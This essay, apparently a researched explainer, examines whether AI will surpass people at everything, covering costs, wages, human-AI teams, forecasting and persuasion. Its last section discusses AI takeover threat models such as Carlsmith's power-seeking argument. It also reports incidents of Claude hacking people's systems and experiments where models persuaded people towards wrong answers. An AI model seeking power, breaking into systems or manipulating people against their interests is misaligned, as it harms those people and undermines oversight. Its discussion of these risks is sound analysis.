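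METR explains this by comparing an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. The picker works cheaply at first, but a second day in the same tree adds little. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks they could be much cheaper, but lower prices would not help much because the agents' improvements had already levelled off. A more capable agent would change the result, and GPT-6 Astra came out two months after METR published these figures. METR tested agents only on their own, and people and agents working together may do better than either alone.

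### What OpenAI spends on its own researchers

OpenAI's use of its own agents shows what one buyer is willing to spend. In mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the company's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. By November, OpenAI put the figure at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the top researchers use up to $23,000. The increase from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Such growth cannot last long, because another year of it would bring the median to almost $10 million a day.

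Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year and produces work worth exactly that, agents can pay for themselves without replacing anybody, by raising the researcher's output by 60%. OpenAI's spending therefore shows that agents are worth their price to the company, or that it expects them to be, but not that they are cheaper than people.

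List prices may overstate what OpenAI gives up when its own researchers use its chips, because the company pays for the chips and electricity. But if it has too few chips to serve every customer, the researchers are using time it could have sold. The list price is then a good measure of the opportunity cost, meaning the value of the chips' best other use. It is too high when the chips would otherwise sit idle.

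A level of AI use that one company can afford may still be too expensive for society. If a billion office workers each used $600,000 of AI a year, the bill would be $600 trillion, about five times the world's annual economic output. If the same use became five to ten times cheaper every year, the bill would fall to between $6 trillion and $24 trillion in two years, which would still be very large but no longer impossible to pay.

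### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of using AI to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this from the prices of AI models and the number of tokens the models used on the tests. They attribute a factor of about three to better software, and the rest to better chips and stronger competition between sellers.

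Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both trends can happen at once. If the price of computing falls to a tenth, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best score becomes ten times as expensive.

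The rates behind these averages vary widely. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science test, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. In programming, the researchers had so little data that their 90% confidence interval runs from a price rise of nearly 50% a year to a 32-fold fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year. In one of its examples, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

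The table combines the two trends, using invented prices. Each year the best system reaches a new level of quality at five times the price of the previous year's best, while the price of every existing level falls to a fifth. A person can do the job at any of these levels for $100.

| Quality | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | $100 | $20 | $4 | $0.80 | $0.16 |
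| Level B | Not available | $500 | $100 | $20 | $4 |
| Level C | Not available | Not available | $2,500 | $500 | $100 |

Machines match the human price for level A immediately, for level B after a year and for level C after two. The best level rises every year, but the level available for $100 rises only every two years. Similarly, scores on the science test improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant. Holding the cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

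The delay grows in this example because the human price stays at $100. If higher levels mean longer jobs, as in METR's measurements, a person would also charge more for them, and the delay could stay short. It could even disappear, since a machine that costs 3% of the human price can become 30 times as expensive and still cost less than a person.

High launch prices therefore delay the use of a new ability more than they prevent it. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model perfectly does so at a cost of $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. It would take about 17 months to fall to the level of a person charging $2,000. If the price fell fivefold each year, that would take two years.

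Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in prices could slow. Developers often cut costs by training a small model to imitate a large one, but there may be a size below which no model is broadly capable. Small models trained this way are more likely to fail outside the tests they do well on, so test scores may make the fall in prices look faster than it is in ordinary use.

### Who would pay to close the last gaps

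A machine may stay worse than people at a task only because few customers want it to improve. Suppose a developer would have to spend $50 million on experts, data and training to make a model better than any person at dating medieval manuscripts by their handwriting. If libraries needed 2,000 such jobs a year and the developer earned $500 on each, it would make $1 million a year and take 50 years to recover its money. The same investment in an ability that earned $20 million a year would pay off in two and a half years.

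General progress could also close the gap without anyone paying for it specifically. This is good for customers but makes a special effort less profitable. If ordinary new models have a 50% chance each year of matching the special one, the developer's advantage will last two years on average (1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2). The ability that earns $20 million a year would then bring in only $40 million, less than it cost. A developer that expects general progress will therefore sensibly wait, and people will stay ahead until that progress comes, or possibly indefinitely if it never does.

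Most broad abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but long-term memory storage did not. In Dynomight's chess experiment, newer models lost to an opponent that an older model beat. Models can evidently improve overall while some skills stay the same or get worse.

Some companies will pay to develop an ability that has little or no market. Google DeepMind, for example, spent heavily on a program that plays Go because it wanted to advance its research and show what it could do. A company that wanted to be the first to build a machine better than people at everything might close the last gaps between machine and human abilities for the same reasons. The cost of closing them may also fall, since AI agents can already do some of the data preparation and run some of the experiments.

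In other cases the machine may already have the ability but cost too much to use. If a system matched the best human experts at a thousand times their price, it would reach their price in three years if its own fell tenfold a year, and in a little over four years if it fell fivefold. This gap is likely to close without special effort, because the same advances in software and chips make many abilities cheaper at once.

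People may therefore keep a few advantages for years because nobody finds it worthwhile to remove them. Step 5 would be true in that case, but for commercial reasons. Kelly makes the stronger claim that the design of any mind prevents it from being best at everything. Under the looser standard of superiority in nearly everything that matters, a commercial gap would usually matter little. Some gaps could still be important, because what customers will pay is an imperfect measure of importance. For example, advice can be important to people who are too poor to pay for it.

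### Comparative advantage

People could also keep working after a machine had surpassed them at every job. Suppose an AI system can do 100 units of research or 20 units of care planning (working out what help a patient needs) in an hour, while a person can do one unit of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five units of research for each unit of care planning, while the person gives up only one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in care planning because the person gives up less research to do it.

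The AI and 20 people, each working for one hour, could divide care planning and research in two simple ways. If the AI plans care and the people do research, they produce 20 units of each. If they swap, the people still produce 20 units of care planning, but the AI produces 100 units of research. The swap adds 80 units of research, so it makes sense to employ the people to plan care even though the AI is 20 times as good at it as each of them.

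Comparative advantage thus concerns who does which job, not who is more able. The AI in this example dominates people whether or not they have jobs. If people keep their jobs in the real economy, that will not prove they are still better than AI at something. Mass unemployment would not prove that AI had surpassed people at everything either, because employers may replace a worker with a machine that does the job less well for much less money.

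In the example, the AI's rent also limits what people can earn. A hospital that needs one unit of care planning can hire a person for an hour or rent the AI for a twentieth of an hour, so the person can charge at most $10 if the AI rents for $200 an hour, or 10 cents if it rents for $2. The person would earn even less by doing research, where the limit is a hundredth of the AI's rent, or $2 in the first case and 2 cents in the second.

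### Whether the jobs would pay enough to live on

The economics writer Noah Smith is the best-known defender of the hopeful view. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that people could still have well-paid work. He reasons that computing power will always be limited, so its owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other jobs to people. Those jobs might pay better than they do today if AI had made society very rich.

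Readers often took Smith to mean that this was certain. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said only that it was possible, and that it requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit because people do not need chips to work, but a shortage of energy would also affect people, who need it for food, heating and transport. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land and human attention that had become more valuable for other purposes, and their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

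Others doubt that comparative advantage protects wages. In *AGI Could Drive Wages Below Subsistence Level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argued that comparative advantage guarantees only that people can find something useful to do. AI workers could multiply much faster than the land, buildings and equipment that workers use. Each additional worker would then add less output, and wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. Barnett allowed that new technology might raise wages enough to offset this.

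The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy's shift from needing people for some tasks to having machines that can do them all. In Smith's summary of their result, wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task. Until then, people can charge a great deal for the few things only they can do. In the same model, shortages of land or energy could push wages down further over time, while innovation could push them up.

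Pascual Restrepo, another economist, reached a related conclusion in 2025. He distinguished work that must increase for the economy to keep growing from work that need not. As computing expands, AI eventually does all of the first kind, and people may keep some of the second. Wages then approach the value of the computing needed to replace a person, and workers' share of national income approaches zero. A small share of a huge economy could still be a good income, so his result does not by itself mean that people would starve.

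The care-planning example shows that this disagreement depends on the price of an additional unit of research. If AI-hours go to research, the rent of one hour equals the price of the 100 units it produces. At $2 a unit, the rent is $200. A person can then earn at most a twentieth of the rent, or $10, which is five times the price of a unit. If the AI became a hundred times better at both jobs and research still sold for $2 a unit, the rent would rise to $20,000 and the person's maximum wage would stay at $10. But if research became so plentiful that another unit sold for only 2 cents, the maximum wage would fall to 10 cents, however useful the research had been in total.

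Smith argues that AI's opportunity cost will never become negligible, however abundant AI is, because a richer society has more to spend and demands more from AI. This is his least convincing point. Demand for computing has risen enormously for decades, yet the price of a given amount of chip performance still falls by 30% a year, according to an estimate used by Gundlach and colleagues. When companies can build more chips, competition pushes the rent of an AI-hour towards the cost of supplying another one, not towards the total value of everything AI does. Smith is more convincing when he points out that chip factories keep getting more expensive, and shortages of chips and power could keep the rent high for years.

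At 10 cents an hour, someone who works ten hours a day earns a dollar, a third of the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty. How much that dollar buys would depend on what else AI makes cheaper. If everything cost a hundredth of today's price, 10 cents would buy what $10 buys now. Software and medical advice might become that cheap, but food and housing need land and energy, which the owners of AI would also want. People who own shares in AI companies or receive money from the government would not have to live on wages.

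A legal limit on data centres, as Smith proposes, would keep AI-hours scarce and help support wages. If it kept the rent at $200 instead of $2, the person in the example could earn up to $10 an hour. But society would get less research, and the higher rent would go to whoever owned the permitted data centres. Taxing the owners and paying everyone an income could protect people while allowing more research, if governments could collect the tax.

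The wage limit applies only when buyers do not care who does the work. Some patients would pay more than $10 to talk to a person about their care, just as people pay to hear a live musician when a recording is nearly free. It is hard to guess how many jobs this preference would support, because nobody has had the chance to choose between people and machines that are better at everything.

The limit also assumes that hiring a person costs nothing beyond the wage. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman's reply to Smith, argues that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world so different from the one economists made it for. Supervision, for example, could matter a great deal. The AI could do a unit of care planning in three minutes, a twentieth of an hour. If it had to spend three minutes explaining each unit to a person and checking the result,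 nobody would gain by hiring the person, even though they would still have a comparative advantage.

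## People with tools as the standard of comparison

An AI system can do a job better than a person but worse than a person using the same system. Step 4 of the sceptical argument, that people's tools keep raising the standard a machine must beat, depends on this possibility.

### Ability outside the brain

The idea that tools extend human intelligence is much older than language models. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) wrote that a person's intellectual effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited". He listed four things that extend people's innate abilities: physical objects, language, methods of working, and training. Someone with the same innate abilities as a modern city-dweller, but from a culture without cars or libraries, could not drive through traffic or request a book. Engelbart therefore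 wanted engineers to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools.

Engelbart imagined an architect designing a house on a screen. The architect chooses the walls and windows, and a computer, which he calls the "clerk", draws the result from any angle. It also calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The ideas come from the architect, and the example doesn't cover a clerk that can design the house too.

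The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, went further and argued that tools can be part of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook should count as a memory because it does the job of one, provided it is reliably there when he needs it. They also cite measurements of people playing the computer game Tetris, who took about 300 milliseconds to rotate a shape with a button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 to rotate it in their heads. Players often pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit, so it helped them think.

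This argument applies equally to machines. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the files where an AI agent keeps its notes are part of the agent's mind. People with tools should therefore be compared with AI systems that also have tools.

François Chollet, who devised the first ARC test, used the idea in 2017 to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He wrote that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and not in brains: "We are our tools." A gifted person 10,000 years ago could not read or write and had little knowledge to build on. Chollet inferred that no single AI could design a better AI than itself, because that takes a whole civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports these claims and answers them one by one in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

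Yudkowsky asks why people's dependence on their tools should slow the progress of an AI that has a fast, permanent connection to its own. His main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without civilisation's knowledge, but Go is unusually favourable to machines because a computer can simulate it perfectly. The program could practise millions of times without any contact with the outside world, but nobody can learn the side effects of a new drug that way.

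### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against superintelligence on the same history. Like Kelly, they deny that intelligence lies on one scale, but the centre fielder example showed that a machine could still surpass humans in every ability. Their other objections are more distinctive.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power, because more capable AI leads to a loss of human control only if the capability gives AI systems power. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it will, and look for ways to align powerful systems with human goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power.

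They also think people can absorb other intelligences into their own, so a person using an AI system can do whatever the system can do. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". This is the main reason they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, since it describes a machine that surpasses people, when people would be using that machine.

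They make an exception for speed. They accept that a person working with a chess engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. But they think that few real tasks need such fast calculation, and that engineers can build narrow automatic tools for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, while people keep control of the whole system. In many other fields, they expect that chance limits performance and that people are already close to that limit. They give two examples, predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

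Speed explains too much if the word is taken broadly, because a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, and every advantage a machine has could then count as speed. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to mean something narrower, which does not account for advantages like AlphaFold's in predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had years to work out a protein's shape, and they already had software, yet for about a decade the best entries in a regular prediction contest scored only around 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold scored 87. People with tools had been far below the limit, and the improvement came from a better tool rather than a better user.

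### Taking away the person

AI almost by definition cannot outperform people who use it, because they can always copy its answers and at least tie. This would be true even if the people contributed nothing themselves. They would, however, need time to copy the answers and access to the same system, and most people lack that access when a company has not released its best model.

A better test is to compare the person and the AI together with the AI alone. Clark and Chalmers point out that if someone takes away Otto's notebook, he becomes less capable. The test here is to take away Otto. If a team scores T and the same AI alone scores M, the person contributes

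T − M.

If a person using an AI contributes nothing to the result, the "amplified human" is just the AI. Only what the person does during the task should count as a contribution. People build every AI system, so if their earlier work counted too, a chess program's victory over the world champion would be a human victory.

Many studies make an easier comparison, between a person with AI and a person without it. Researchers call it augmentation when the person does better with AI, and synergy only when the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) reviews 84 groups of chess studies. In it, Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that evidence of augmentation does not establish synergy. A weak player who copies an engine's moves will play far better than before, but no better than the engine.

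The person does not have to be as good as the machine to contribute something. Suppose both estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a bridge. Neither is consistently too high or too low, but the AI has a typical error of a and the person a typical error of p. If the correlation between their errors is r, giving the person's estimate some weight improves on the AI alone when

r < a/p.

In the table, the AI's typical error is 10 and the correlation is 0.3.

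| Person's typical error | Best weight for the person | Team's error with the best weight | Team's error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 11% | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| 40 | 0% | 10.0 | 22.0 |

Someone whose errors are twice as large as the AI's can still improve the AI's result slightly, because the two make partly different mistakes. But that person has to defer to the AI almost completely. A team that gives both members' answers equal weight does worse than the AI would alone.

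Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He borrows a parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to prove that no machine can be larger than a person. They argue that size has several dimensions, and that a person standing on a train is larger than the train or the person alone. Alexander says that Mozart and Einstein may be hard to rank by intelligence, but that Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew. He concludes that people can ignore such puzzles when the difference is big enough.

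The train example also shows a weakness in the test. A person on the roof adds to the total height, so T − M is greater than zero, but most of the height is still the train's. A positive T − M therefore shows that the person is useful, but it doesn't show that people have kept up with the machine. To support step 4, a sceptic would need to show that people's contributions stay large as AI improves.

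### When people stopped helping chess programs

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could use a computer. They tied 3–3, according to History of Information's *The First “Advanced” or “Freestyle” or “Centaur” Human & Computer Chess Event*. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the computers seem to have removed much of his advantage.

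Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" chess tournaments let people use any software during their games. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, writes that the mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, found a less clear advantage when he compared the moves in 850 performances from these tournaments with those in about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. He judged the moves with a stronger program from 2013. The teams had 42 of the best 50 performances, and 85 of the best 100, when he ranked them by how often they chose that program's preferred move. But they did slightly worse than the programs when he ranked them by the average size of their errors. The teams may have lost some accuracy because they had less time than many of the programs.

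When the same chess players competed in ordinary, mixed and engine-only tournaments, their success with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their success without them.

A team of people and software was still the best freestyle chess player in 2014, according to History of Information. The human usually decided which program to trust when several disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that for years engines had been too strong for choosing between them to make sense. Newer engines differ so much in how they work that choosing has become useful again, but a program now does it.

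Shoresh's experiment supports the same conclusion. He combined Leela, a self-taught chess engine, with Maia, a much weaker program that imitates human players. The pair could play better than Leela alone, given the right choice between their moves at each turn, so even a weaker, human-like partner can help. But a network that Shoresh trained to make this choice, without giving it any expert knowledge of chess, chose better than a chess expert did.

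People lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes games from the 2010s that he won by finding moves engines had missed. In one, the engines recommended castling, which led to a drawn endgame, but he found a rook move that led to a won one. He writes that neural-network engines have since changed everything. Strong tournaments now sometimes end without a single win. Edwards became world champion with only two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error. The other came when an opponent withdrew, according to a commenter in the forum discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*.

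Another commenter in that discussion replies that many draws do not prove that people add nothing. That is correct, because two nearly perfect sides usually draw even if a person has improved the moves slightly. But by then the improvement no longer wins games. In chess, people seem to have remained useful partners for 10 to 20 years after the best machine beat the best person. There is no reason to expect the same interval in other fields.

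### Experiments on people working with AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied the test to many tasks. They gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and calculated 370 effect sizes. Each is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, an effect size of −0.23 means that the team scored 2.3 points lower on average.

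*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The two collections of studies hardly overlap.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

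In both analyses, AI helped people, but on average the team did worse than its better member would have done alone. In the 2024 analysis, the team beat both members on tasks where people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but the two together only 69%.

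Some arithmetic shows why the second task is so hard for people. A review is either genuine or fake, so when the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is right and the person wrong in 0.73 × 0.45 = 33% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.27 × 0.55 = 15%, so the AI is right in about 69% of disagreements. Unless people can tell when the AI is wrong, overruling it lowers the score on average, so they should always side with it, and then they contribute nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

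These results count against step 4, but they may underestimate what people could contribute. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Dividing the work between people and AI may be better. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. On average, those teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, teams with some division of labour did better than other teams, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. That analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so most of the AI systems in it are weaker than today's.

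The larger loss in 2026 does not prove that people are becoming worse partners, because the margins of error overlap and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. But if AI overtakes people at more tasks, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. If people got better at deferring to AI, the loss could disappear while they still added nothing.

### Forecasting and persuasion

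Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions concern tasks where they believe chance limits everyone. Alexander agrees there is such a limit, but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. The best forecaster in a city will usually beat the best in a village, and methods have improved too. He writes that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, in 2010 "superforecasters" (amateurs with exceptional records), and in 2020 teams of superforecasters. He admits that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have less room for improvement than other fields.

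In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that no AI had won it before. Luck affects any single contest, so a comparison of teams is better evidence. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is too little to rule out chance. The spring 2026 comparison was similarly close, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

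Metaculus bases such scores on the probabilities that each side gave to what actually happened. The difference is

100 × ln(p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>2</sub>),

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two probabilities. If the professionals gave an event a 60% chance, a lead of 20 points means that the bots gave it 49%, while a lead of 0.26 means that they gave it 59.8%.

This tie does not yet refute the prediction. If both sides are already as accurate as chance allows, they will stay level. If the bots were still improving and were just passing the professionals in the summer of 2026, they will soon be clearly ahead. The bots closed the gap quickly, which favours the second explanation, but the next few rounds will provide much better evidence. The questions also covered more than the geopolitical events that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

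Forecasting may also be a task where people can still contribute to a team. The two sides are almost equally accurate, so by the formula above, averaging their forecasts should beat either one unless they make exactly the same errors. The benefit could be small, though. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging would reduce the typical error by only 2.5%.

Evidence about persuasion is less favourable to the prediction. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people held short online debates with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive of the two in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a person. But participants lose nothing by changing their minds in such a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor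 had already objected to tests like this because they wanted evidence about people acting against their own interests.

Another 2025 experiment, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, comes closer. More than 1,200 people took part in a quiz that paid for correct answers, while a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk the quiz takers into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the human persuaders. Those it steered towards wrong answers earned less, so it did persuade people to act against their interests. But the human persuaders were not trained. The sums were also small and the quiz takers did not know they were harming themselves, so talking someone into handing over their savings could be much harder.

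Persuasion does not seem to have reached its limit either. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive about political issues, though the same methods often made its claims less accurate. These studies compared AI with people or with other AI. They did not test whether a skilled negotiator can make a persuasive model even more persuasive, and step 4 depends on the answer.

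### Two proofs about fluids

Mathematics offers a recent comparison between AI working largely alone and people working with AI. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is up to 880,000 agent-hours.

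On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that a flow can blow up without any outside force. They used AI heavily, and a computer can check a version of their proof. The mathematician Terence Tao described the result that month. It is stronger than a proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth force. Zero force counts as smooth, so their proof answers that question too, but a proof that relies on a nonzero force would not show that a flow can blow up without one.

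Credit for the first proof is in dispute. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model.

Comparing the two proofs does not isolate what the people contributed. The second proof seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor, since two people with AI went beyond what thousands of agents had published ten weeks earlier. But the two efforts had different amounts of time, used different methods and probably different models, and the second could draw on anything useful in the first. A proper test would give the same AI the same problem and the same budget, once with the mathematicians and once without them. The first proof is easier to interpret in one respect, because the agents did not need a person to guide each step of a proof that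 mathematicians had sought for decades, however much they owed to earlier human ideas.

### What people may still add

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They point out that anyone who has hired a company to write software knows how hard it is to say exactly what one wants. They do not expect people to approve every decision. They write that requiring this either slows the work so much that less careful competitors win, or leads people to approve decisions automatically. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

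Some of this work is an intellectual ability that machines may acquire. An AI system can already question a customer and turn the answers into a specification, and it may learn to do so better than a human manager. Choosing the goal is different because it does not depend on having more skill. A couple who want a house are no better at architecture than their architect, but they are the authority on whether they want a garden, even if the architect could have predicted their answer. They would still choose the goal if the architect were a machine better than people at everything.

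Tests can measure only part of the ability to judge what is valuable. A machine could learn to predict which theorems mathematicians will find interesting or which novels readers will love, and testers could score those predictions. But no test can settle what people ought to care about without first assuming an answer. People may reasonably want to keep such decisions for themselves even when a machine gives good advice.

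People may also belong in the team because someone has to be responsible, even if they are no more able than the AI. For example, a hospital may need a doctor to sign a treatment plan so that the patient can hold someone accountable. The plan improves if the doctor catches errors that the AI missed. If the doctor signs every plan unchanged, the signature only changes who is liable, and T − M is zero.

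Access to the physical world is the most practical of these contributions. AI systems still depend on people to run many experiments, examine patients and repair machines. Robots may take over much of this work, and a technician who follows an AI's instructions adds little to the ideas being tested. But some access depends on permission rather than skill. For example, a drug trial needs patients who agree to take part, even if a very capable AI designed the drug.

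## Whether catastrophe requires superiority in everything

People could stay ahead of machines at something and still lose control to them. Step 6 of the sceptical argument, that a takeover is unlikely because no system will dominate people, holds only if this cannot happen. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly lists five assumptions behind the fear of a takeover, finds no evidence for any of them, and calls the idea "more akin to a religious belief". Stiefel and Coggan write that the thermodynamics of computation makes a takeover "highly unlikely anytime soon".

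Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion applies only to a takeover by a superintelligence. Even if nobody can build one, a lesser system might still take over. Stiefel and Coggan list manipulation, superior planning and direct force as ways a superintelligence could control people. A system might become good enough at these to take over without matching the computation of one human brain, let alone 8 billion.

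Kelly's squirrels are a counterexample to his own inference. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are, but people are better at planning, cooperating and making tools, so people decide whether a wood becomes a car park.

Greater intelligence is not always enough to give control either. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to the mice.

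### Abilities that bring power

In his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith defines the dangerous kind of AI by three properties, none of which requires superiority in everything. The first, "advanced capability", means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system must also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what it would gain by having power over people.

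This is only the first of six premises in his argument. The others are that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some of these systems will seek power in harmful ways, that this will leave people permanently without power, and that the result will be a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six would come true by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. Someone can therefore accept his definition and still think a takeover unlikely, for example because they expect developers to make AI safe.

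His fifth premise concerns the total power that many AI systems gain. Kelly's prediction that "no one entity" will do everything better than people does not apply to this case, because several systems with different strengths could cover one another's weaknesses.

A human advantage is more reassuring in some abilities than in others. If testers list 100 abilities, eight of which bring power, and people stay ahead at ten chosen at random, there is a 42% chance that none of those ten brings power. But real advantages are not random. In late 2026, machines are weak at long projects and at learning on the job, and a bid for power would probably require both. Sceptics therefore have a better case when they point to these particular weaknesses than when they argue that some weakness will always exist. Carlsmith allows that the general worry about creating agents more intelligent than people may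 depend on machines replacing more of human thinking than his definition requires.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay archived on Gwern's website, accepts most of Kelly's premises but rejects his conclusion. It agrees that intelligence cannot be infinite, that its growth may not be exponential, that silicon may be bad at human-style thinking and that no mind can be best at everything. But it argues that an AI whose goals conflict with those of humans could be dangerous even if all of this is true. The AI would only have to be much better at the relevant kinds of problem than people are at defending themselves. The essay concedes that the physical world is slow and that obtaining materials could be the main obstacle for a young AI, but then assumes that the AI already has them, which leaves out much of what a sceptic would want to discuss.

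Harm short of a takeover requires less ability still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a list of criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety. The list includes incidents in which Claude was "hacking random people". Anthropic told Congress, in a letter that it later walked back, that these were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Whatever the cause, the incidents were nothing like a takeover, and the model did not have to be better than people at everything to break into their systems.

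### One skill with wide effects

Cryptography keeps payments, passwords and messages private with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses come from the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rely on different mathematics.

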